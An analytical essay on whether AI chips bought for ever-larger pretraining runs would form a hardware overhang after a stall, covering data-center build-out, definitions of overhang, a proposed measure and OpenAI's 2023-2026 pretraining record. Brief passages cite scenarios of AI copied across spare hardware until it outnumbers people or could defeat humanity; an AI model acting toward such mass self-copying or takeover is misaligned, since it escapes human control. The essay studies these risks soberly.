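# Installed AI computing capacity as a hardware overhang if pretraining stalls

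## What would a pretraining stall leave behind?

A hardware overhang is existing hardware that people could quickly use for more capable AI once they find a suitable method. Companies ordered a very large stock of AI chips between 2023 and 2025, partly because they expected ever larger training runs to keep producing better models. If those runs stopped doing so, the chips and the buildings that house them would still exist, and developers might use them to scale up a later method much faster than if they had to order new hardware.

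Suppose a lab in 2024 has just spent three months training a model on 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the time. Its researchers expect a run ten times larger to produce a much better model, so the lab signs for a data center with 200,000 of the chips. During the year or two it takes to build the site, the lab concludes from smaller tests that the larger run would improve the model too little to earn back its cost. The lab now has 200,000 chips, a power supply and probably a multi-year contract, but it no longer wants to do the training run it ordered them for.

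### How labs use and count compute

Pretraining is the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, images and other data. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining stalls when larger runs no longer bring gains worth their cost. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts (called rollouts), and the model learns from the scores. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, for customers or for the lab's own staff. Researchers also need chips for experiments, in which they test what works before committing to the final training run that produces the released model. The same assessment found that since early 2025 improvements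 had come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computing during inference, a shift that many people read as a stall.

"Compute" means either computing capacity or the number of arithmetic operations performed with it, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A training run's total is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the utilization (the share of peak speed that goes to useful work), and the run's length in seconds. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, assumes 10^15 operations a second for an H100 and a utilization of 30 percent. With those figures, the imaginary lab's first run takes 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7,800,000, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The next run it planned would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the same figure for Grok 4, a model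 that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025.

Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion a second. That rate is about twice the speed used in the calculation above, because chips do arithmetic faster on such short numbers. Google's TPUv7 chip equals about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the unit an imperfect proxy, because real performance can differ from the specifications.

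Companies usually announce capacity in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. One gigawatt is about what Seattle draws on average. Some companies count only the computing equipment, while others count the whole site, including cooling. A site planned for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, has 1.4 GW by the first measure and about 2 GW by the second, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). A gigawatt also supports more computing with each generation of chips. The power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) come to 1,453 watts for an H100 with its share of supporting equipment, and 2,090 watts for Nvidia's later GB200, which counts as 2.53 H100e. One gigawatt of computing equipment therefore provides about 690,000 H100e with H100s and 1.2 million H100e with GB200s.

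### Why orders outlive the forecast

How long a lab waits for compute depends on how much it wants. Epoch AI estimated the delays as follows:

| What the lab needs | Its investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Chips of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A data center | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
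| A new chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The wait grows by roughly one year for every tenfold increase in compute. Developers can rent compute without waiting only because a cloud company ordered the hardware earlier.

Construction times at actual sites vary a good deal. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. At the gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI tracks through satellite images and permits, the time from construction to operation runs from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Electricity can take longer than the building. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* gives 18 to 24 months for the shell in most American markets, but a national average of four years to get power after requesting it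 from a utility. Epoch AI assumes that once the roof is finished, it takes another 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

Fast growth makes the delay between ordering and installing hardware matter more. Suppose a company triples its capacity every year and has to order two years ahead. When it loses faith in larger training runs, it has one unit of capacity working and eight more on order, because it had planned to run nine units two years later. With a one-year delay, it would have two on order. So most of the hardware that a forecast called for can still be on order when the forecast turns out to be wrong.

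Companies know this and try to limit their exposure. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote that compute requires "commitments made years in advance" and that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage. Friar says OpenAI therefore rents rather than owns, keeps its contracts flexible and commits capital in tranches as demand appears. This shortens the order book in the sum above and leaves more of the risk with the cloud companies that own the chips.

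### The size of the build-out

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity over time in gigawatts. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to roughly 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e. The 90 percent interval for the 2025 estimate is 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI therefore added nearly nine-tenths of its end-2025 power capacity in the previous two years.

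In January 2025, with about 0.6 GW in use, OpenAI committed to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The program, called Stargate, began at Abilene, Texas, where construction started in the second quarter of 2024 and half of the eight buildings were running by April 2026. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Abilene site at $32 billion and its planned computing power at more than 250 times that of the cluster used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected five of the other six American sites not to be complete until the end of 2028.

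Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. About 16 million of these were in operation by then if a chip takes one quarter to get from sale to service, or about 12 million if it takes two. The lag is a rough guess. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and of weeks by the end of the year, while overheating racks delayed many GB200 systems for months after delivery. Still, the 4 to 8 million H100e sold but not yet in operation exceed the combined fleet of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Epoch AI puts at under 4 million, and this backlog arose without a stall. Those three labs and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's working total.

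Nvidia's reported data center revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $115.3 billion two years later, according to figures Epoch AI collected. Nvidia took in another $131.4 billion from data centers over the next three quarters.

### Where surplus capacity can go

A customer that sees the stall early enough can cancel before delivery, but this does not always remove the capacity. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft joined the developer, Crusoe, on the adjacent 900 MW site. But at Crusoe's Goodnight site, also in Texas, the plan shrank from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

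Cancellations are poor evidence of a stall, though, because builders cancel projects for many other reasons. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that at least 47 large American data center projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused that year. In the Korean account *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, 정 (2026) blames power shortages, permits and the burden of financing.

The owner can leave installed chips idle, either switched off or doing no work, but this saves little besides electricity. A gigawatt of server capacity typically costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and switching the machines off recovers none of that money. It is hard to tell from published totals how much compute is idle. Epoch AI's estimates for each lab count the chips available to it but don't measure how heavily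 the lab uses them.

The lab can also move the chips to other work, such as inference, RL or experiments. Labs change these proportions all the time. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025, whereas research had taken the larger share in 2024. That shift didn't require taking chips away from researchers, because OpenAI's reported cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, and half of the second bill is more than all of the first. In a stall, the lab would instead be moving chips out of a shrinking activity, and the result would depend on whether its other activities could use them. They could have in the spring of 2026, when Epoch AI reported that supply was tight and that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year.

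Finally, the holder can rent or sell the capacity to someone else. The best-documented case is Colossus 1, which is about the size of the imaginary lab's order, with 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones. SpaceX, which took over xAI in early 2026, had wanted to train its most advanced models across Colossus 1 and two other sites more than ten miles away. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the plan failed because the connections between the sites were slow and the mix of chip generations forced faster chips to wait for slower ones. 卜 relays their account in *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* and adds that SpaceX kept its newer sites for its own models.

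The tenant was a competitor, Anthropic. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and it can end the deal on three months' notice. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), SpaceX describes the deal in its stock market filing as a way to earn money from unused compute. Google signed for another 110,000 chips from October. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money from such rentals. The reported trouble at Colossus 1 was technical and unrelated to falling returns from pretraining. Even so, when one frontier lab could not use its hardware as planned, another took it over in place.

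### What the overhang worry needs

Idle chips would be available immediately for a scale-up after a stall, while chips whose orders were canceled would not be part of the overhang. Chips serving customers or tenants would be available only if someone gave up a paying use. The worry about a sudden scale-up therefore depends on five claims all being true. Even if each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33%.

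1. Larger pretraining runs stop paying. If they go on paying, labs use the capacity for the purpose they ordered it for.
2. The capacity survives until the new method appears. Chips age, and owners can cancel what has not yet arrived.
3. Someone can redirect it, at an acceptable cost and in the time available, away from whatever it is doing by then.
4. It suits the successor method, a later way of building AI that overtakes today's pretrained transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models). A method that needed a very different balance of memory, communication and arithmetic might gain little from H100s.
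5. The method can use it quickly. If its developers need years of experiments, new software or new data before they can fill a large cluster, ordinary construction has time to supply the chips anyway.

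## Must hardware be idle to count as an overhang?

The third claim, that someone can redirect the chips, depends on which chips count as available. If the hypothetical lab gives up its large training run, most of its 200,000 chips will probably go to customers and experiments, and only a few will be idle. The lab then has a large overhang if busy chips that it could take back are counted, and almost none otherwise. Most published definitions allow busy chips to count, but they differ on what the hardware would be used for.

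### How the meaning shifted

Later writers usually trace the term to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) call the idea "computing overhang" in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. They suppose that computers keep getting cheaper for decades while no one can write the software for human-level AI. When someone writes that software, cheap hardware is plentiful, and the AI can be copied across it until there are more AIs than people.

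The hardware in this story need not have been idle, since a project could get it by paying for it. The summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of his book, describes a project growing by orders of magnitude simply by buying more hardware.

*Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines the term as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of hardware to running powerful AI as soon as the software exists. Diverted hardware was usually doing something else before, so this definition doesn't require the hardware to be idle. The same page describes the opposite case, in which the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive. Powerful AI is then rare for a time.

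*Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, emphasizes software instead. In its account, an overhang arises when new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

By 2023 the largest models took thousands of chips to train, and the term had come to cover training as well. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a government that caps the size of training runs and later lifts the cap. It defines the overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable, especially by scaling up training compute, if they wanted to and were allowed to. This can be measured in orders of magnitude of training compute. The definition also fits a pretraining stall, when labs are allowed to do a larger run but don't want to. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, also used the term "compute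 overhang" that year, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He didn't define it, but used it while arguing that reaching human-level AI sooner would make later progress more gradual.

The LessWrong post *Taboo “compute overhang”* complains that people use the term to mean different things. When its author asked some friends for a definition, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post considers this definition useless because good enough methods would need very little hardware, so the answer depends entirely on which methods one assumes. It recommends that people define the term whenever they use it. If there has to be a standard meaning, the post prefers the extent to which the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. By that definition, the world's total supply of chips matters less than how many a single lab could use if it wanted to.

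A commenter on the post suggested separating overhangs before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work. An overhang exists before AGI to the degree that someone could invent an algorithm that reaches AGI before labs have scaled training as far as they could. The overhang after AGI is the room for improvement in the first such system, whose algorithms would probably be wasteful. AI-assisted research might get much more intelligence out of the same amount of compute. A pretraining stall mostly affects the overhang before AGI, since it leaves labs with more hardware than their largest runs have used. The room for better software after AGI would exist however much hardware labs had.

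### One large run or many copies

These definitions don't distinguish between using the hardware to train one system with far more compute than any before it and using it to run a great many copies of an already trained system.

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A reader of AI Impacts' post guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. On those figures, the training cluster could run 1,250 copies of the finished model, each serving many users at once. The reader also expected the gap to widen as models grow. A model three times as large needs about three times as much compute to run but nine times as much to train, because developers also train larger models on more data.

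devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, worked out the number of copies for a real cluster. Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on about 24,000 chips. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second with a model of that size. If each copy needs 40 tokens a second, a chip can run 50 copies and the cluster 1.2 million. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* starts instead from a forecast of what the first human-level system would cost to train and to run. Spending the training compute a second time would run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

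Both calculations count arithmetic and leave out memory. A commenter on devrandom's post objected that each copy also needs private working memory for the text it is handling. If a future model had 100 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each copy's private memory took up 1 percent as much space as the model, a million copies would need about 10 million chips. The commenter's assumptions are as speculative as devrandom's, but they show that memory needs could reduce the number of copies per chip from 50 to well below one.

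An overhang of model copies can appear even if no chip was ever idle. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about superhuman AI, points out that when a training run ends, the hardware used for it becomes free. A lab that kept every chip busy until the end of training could start running copies of the model the next day.

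### A measure of overhang

For a single large run, the definition in *Cruxes for overhang* can be turned into a formula:

overhang(T) = log₁₀(C_T / C_max)

Here C_T is the compute that a developer could gather for one run within T months, and C_max is the compute of the largest run so far. A value of 0 means the developer could just match the largest run, 1 means ten times as much compute, and 2 means a hundred times. A negative value means the developer could not repeat that run. When both runs last equally long and use similar chips at the same utilization, C_T / C_max is the ratio of their chip counts.

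The imaginary lab used 20,000 H100s for its largest run and now has 200,000 at the new site. After the stall, tenants use 80,000 of them, the lab uses 106,000 for its own products, RL and experiments, and 14,000 are idle. The 7 percent idle share comes from an illustration in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, where Larsen and Dean (2026) call for labs to publish audited figures on how they use their compute. That share covers spare machines kept ready, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Some idle capacity of this kind is normal even in a lab that is short of chips.

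| Chips counted | Number | Multiple of the largest run | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips only | 14,000 | 0.7 | −0.15 |
| Idle chips and the lab's own other uses | 120,000 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Idle chips, own uses and chips rented to others | 200,000 | 10 | 1.00 |

The lab could not repeat its pre-stall run with idle chips alone, but with the whole site it could do the tenfold larger run it originally planned. Most of the difference comes from the lab's own busy chips, and the tenants' chips add much less. The measure is also not very sensitive to errors about how many busy chips the lab could spare. If the lab had to keep 40,000 of its own chips on products it could not interrupt, the middle figure would fall from 0.78 to 0.60.

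The choice of T decides which row applies. The lab can start using idle chips within days and might clear its own work off busy ones in a month, but it has to give tenants notice before taking back the chips they rent. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic for Colossus 1 shows how much the terms matter. Either party can end the contract on three months' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's filing that Willison (2026) quotes. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease, with the right to cancel on 90 days' notice only after that. By his account, SpaceX could not have had the chips back within six months of signing. Musk had asked for the short lease and told Anthropic that "we might need it back at some point".

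Chips like these also appear in two companies' fleets. SpaceX rents them to Anthropic, which uses them itself and could put them into a large training run without asking another customer to give them up. Adding up all the labs' overhangs would count these chips twice.

Idle chips matter much more for running copies of a model, which the measure does not cover. At devrandom's rate of 50 copies per chip, the lab's 14,000 idle H100s could run 700,000 copies of a model the size of that Llama 3, though they are too few to repeat the training run. Copies can also work on scattered machines, whereas the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results.

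### The case for counting only idle chips

Putting an idle chip to work costs its owner little more than electricity. Diverting a busy chip also costs whatever its present use would have brought in, which for a chip rented to someone else is at least the rent. In November 2026 SpaceX was offering H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, for about $5 an hour, according to *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). At that price, if the imaginary lab took back the 80,000 chips it rents out for a three-month run, it would lose about $880 million in rent. The loss could be larger for chips that serve the lab's own customers, since some of those customers would switch to a competitor and stay there. Diverting chips that run experiments would slow the lab's research, perhaps including research on the method it wants to scale up.

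Given these costs, one can argue that a busy fleet contains no surplus, because a new method has to be worth more than the chips' present uses, just as it would have to be worth the price of new chips. One commenter in *Superintelligence 6* similarly argued against Bostrom that if hardware is cheap and helps make AI more capable, developers will already be using a lot of it before they reach human-level AI, leaving little for a sudden jump. Another commenter thought the hardware overhang had probably been used up already.

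Counting busy chips also risks finding an overhang everywhere. Any lab that uses a small part of its fleet for its largest run would have one, whether in a boom or a stall. Even in the shortage of spring 2026, labs with large inference fleets would have had a substantial overhang by this count, so the measure doesn't seem very useful for identifying surplus hardware.

### The case for counting chips that a lab could redeploy

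The commenters' objection is strongest if the new method improves gradually along with the hardware. In a pretraining stall, however, the lab has stopped making its runs larger and has found other work for the chips. Had the larger run gone ahead, it would have used all 200,000 chips, C_max would have risen tenfold and the overhang would have been zero. After the stall, C_max stays at 20,000 chips' worth, and the overhang is 1 even if every chip is busy. So a stall can create an overhang just by keeping the largest run small while the fleet grows. The measure can also be high during a chip shortage without being wrong, because the shortage only makes the chips more expensive to divert.

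Whether a lab would give up $880 million in rent depends on what it expects to gain. Equivalent new capacity would cost about $5 billion at Epoch AI's typical price per gigawatt and take a year or two to arrive. The lab would then own that capacity for years, so this comparison makes diversion look somewhat better than it is. Still, a lab that believed it had found a much better method, and feared that a competitor would find it too, could easily decide that losing three months of rent was the cheaper option. One commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* uses the term in roughly this way, to mean both how far AI is from being the most valuable use of compute and what would happen if it became that use.

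Labs have already given up working products to free up compute. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would close Sora, its video app, which Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes as consuming significant compute. The closure also ended a deal for Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reports that the company cited trade-offs on products with high compute costs. Tangermann's *Slopped Out* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted the compute for coding and business products based on its next model.

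This is only moderate evidence that a lab would divert its chips after a breakthrough. Sora was already in decline, with downloads down 45 percent by January, and the compute apparently went to other products rather than to one huge training run. OpenAI also announced the shutdown without setting a date, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly a lab could move its chips. But OpenAI did move busy chips for an ordinary commercial reason, even though it meant giving up a product, and a breakthrough would presumably be a stronger reason.

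The cost of diverting chips also changes with the rental market. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12 in November 2026, and that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. While SpaceX looks for a new tenant, it could use those chips itself and give up only potential rent. If a stall reduced demand for chips, rents would fall further, and diverting a busy chip would cost little more than switching on an idle one.

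### A fleet full of paying customers

Suppose all 200,000 of the imaginary lab's chips are now serving paying customers, with half the chips serving the lab's own customers and half serving its tenants' customers. If only idle chips count, the lab has no compute for a new run, and the formula has no finite value. If every chip the lab could take back within three months counts, the overhang is still 1.

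Suppose a researcher at the lab then finds a successor method that seems to improve steadily with more compute. At $5 per chip-hour, using the whole site for three months would cost about $2.2 billion in lost rent or its equivalent. The lab would be unlikely to risk that much on a first result. It would probably take a few thousand chips from its least profitable work, test the method on those, and add more as the tests succeeded. By the time it wanted the whole site, it would have better evidence that the method was worth the cost. A definition of overhang that counts only idle chips excludes this scale-up, even though the lab could carry it out and would have good reason to.

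Counting idle chips can also miss large changes in how a lab uses its fleet. Larsen and Dean's proposal would have labs move compute from research on more capable AI to other uses. In their illustration, the share for that research falls from 64 to 19 percent and the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, while the idle share stays at 7 percent. Although the idle share is unchanged, reversing the policy later would mean taking chips away from customers, which could cost the lab far more than reshuffling its own research.

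Counting every busy chip errs in the opposite direction, because it assumes that the lab will accept any loss to free them. Redeployable compute must therefore mean chips that the holder could move within a stated time and at a loss it would accept, and both limits should appear next to the figure. For the fleet in the table, the overhang is −0.15 if the lab will give up nothing. It is 0.78 if the lab will interrupt its own work for a month or more, and 1.00 if it will also forgo $880 million in rent and can wait for the tenants' notice to expire. The loss a lab would accept depends on how good the new method looks, which nobody can know before it exists.

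Even a fleet in full use may be easy to switch to running many copies of a new model. Chips that serve an old model to the lab's customers can serve a better one to the same customers, often after little more than loading it into memory. The lab would have to turn customers away only if it wanted the copies for its own work, such as research.

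## Did pretraining stall between 2023 and 2026?

The overhang worry assumes that larger pretraining runs stop producing worthwhile gains. Many people thought this had happened in the years after GPT-4, so that period is the closest thing to a test of the assumption. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 help settle what happened. OpenAI's pretraining improved very little between 2023 and the end of 2025, apart from one large model, and then improved quickly. Anthropic's seems to have kept improving throughout.

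### Why people spoke of a stall

In the fall of 2024, journalists began reporting that scaling was dead because AI companies were getting too little from larger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the reports, since it was very large for its time but many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

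GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI had trained each earlier whole-numbered GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before, so a GPT-5 on the same trend would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5.

Other labs had slowed down too. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold over the same period, but they didn't produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat its competitors on benchmarks. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any model before it, yet reviewers did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

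### Why OpenAI held back

Epoch AI thinks the main reason was that RL had become a better use of extra compute. Labs had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all the later stages together. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to put far more compute into RL, and tripling the compute for the later stages then improved a model at least as much as tripling the compute for pretraining. In Epoch AI's rough example, a model like GPT-4.5 might take $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training could produce a model about as good, for roughly a ninth of the total cost.

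OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5. But RL takes more time and compute on a larger model, because the model has to generate every rollout. RL also takes many experiments and a large supply of suitable training tasks. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023, so OpenAI scaled up RL on a smaller model as far as it could in the time it had.

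OpenAI was also short of chips. You estimates in Transformer that it had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up about half of them for three months. He calls this "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also needed chips for customers and experiments. The run may have needed an even larger share. By the arithmetic used earlier for the imaginary lab, 10^27 FLOP takes about 430,000 H100s for three months, more than the 386,000 H100e that OpenAI probably had at the end of 2024.

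OpenAI's computing capacity also grew too slowly to continue the old trend. Releasing a model trained with 100 times the compute every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, but OpenAI's grew about fourfold. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years, so one starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would take until the middle of 2026.

A shortage of chips is the opposite of an overhang, since the lab wants to do the larger run and can't. The better returns from RL come closer to a pretraining stall, because labs could gain more by using the same chips for RL than for a larger pretraining run. But by one estimate, labs were increasing RL compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL starting at 1 percent of pretraining compute would catch up in eight months, and scaling it further would then take as much compute as scaling pretraining. For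 this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more compute than it used for GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.4-fold during 2025. If the company did no training run larger than GPT-4.5 that year, log₁₀(C_T / C_max) rose by about 0.64, even though the chips were in use. Epoch AI noticed the same gap between available compute and the size of training runs, and wrote that scaling "could come back with a vengeance".

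### What OpenAI's loss figures show

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives a probability to every possible next token, including "chocolate". Repeating this for N tokens gives the loss, also called log-perplexity:

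log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave three such tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25, the log-perplexity is about 0.73. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, here about 2.1, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

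OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pretraining figures on November 22, 2026, partly to support a proposal for common limits on training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, so progress in AI follows progress in prediction. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the pre-RL version of each on the same held-out code from its codebase, so the results isolate pretraining.

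*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, three years of the earlier decline would take about five months. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

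People have read the same chart in opposite ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3. Raschka sees confirmation that pretraining never reached a plateau and had merely become boring compared with RL. GPT-4.5 helps reconcile the two readings. Its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4's and about the same as that of the much later GPT-5.5, so a larger run still improved prediction. OpenAI then went back to models with weaker pretraining because they were cheaper and RL could make up the difference. The chart therefore also supports Epoch AI's outside estimate that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

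AI progress as a whole sped up in 2024 and 2025, as gains from reinforcement learning (RL) more than offset any slowdown in pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At 6 points a year, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years.

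### How much of the acceleration came from compute?

Part of the change in OpenAI's curve may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict, so log-perplexity can rise even if the model is no worse. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many distinct tokens, so the switch could have hidden some of OpenAI's progress in 2024, which would make the earlier line too flat and the ratio of seven too high. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artifact, and a change of tokenizer in 2024 can't explain a turn in 2026.

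If the break is real, the release of a backlog could explain much of it. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, and then used a "compute overhang". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about that month, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the leading hypothesis.

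On gw's account, 2026 saw a small version of the scale-up that people worry a hardware overhang would allow. OpenAI had added chips for two years while its largest runs stayed about the same size, and it then learned how to use them. It did this by making ordinary pretraining work, without a successor method. gw's account also differs from Epoch AI's on why the slowdown happened. If OpenAI tried to scale up and failed, the low returns from GPT-4.5 are better evidence about the company's engineering than about pretraining in general.

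Part of the improvement only brought OpenAI back to the level of GPT-4.5, which had reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5 in early 2025 with older methods and a large run. Returning to runs of that size could have produced the fall in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but better methods could also have produced it with a smaller run. Only the fall from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 took OpenAI beyond anything it had released before.

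Data is another candidate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Since the two gains were mostly independent, they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or a little less than a doubling each year. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per run, millions of times less than a frontier lab uses, and they warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

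They also think better model designs have mattered mainly by making much larger runs possible, because they keep training stable and limit memory use. If so, the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate even in principle. For example, if OpenAI fixed a fault that had kept it from scaling up, the resulting fall in loss required both the fix and the chips.

A lab could still use its own records to divide most of the credit for a better model between compute and methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A lab trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and, a year later, a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The older methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model. Compute therefore grew threefold, and the better methods seem to be worth another factor of about 3.3.

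But some methods help more in larger runs, so Davidson would have the lab also train a model with the new methods and only the old 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model. Then the new methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 at the old scale, and the remaining factor of 1.3 appeared only because the lab also had more compute.

Outsiders know neither how much compute OpenAI used to train its models nor the results of such scaled-down runs. Raschka asks for the simpler of the two, the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates. If loss fell along the old curve as compute increased, new hardware would explain the acceleration. If GPT-6.2 had a much lower loss than older methods could have reached with the same compute, better algorithms or data would explain most of it. Losses on text other than OpenAI's own code would also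 help, because a lab can lower a model's loss on code by adding more code to the training data. Compute and better methods probably both contributed, but without these figures any more exact division would be a guess.

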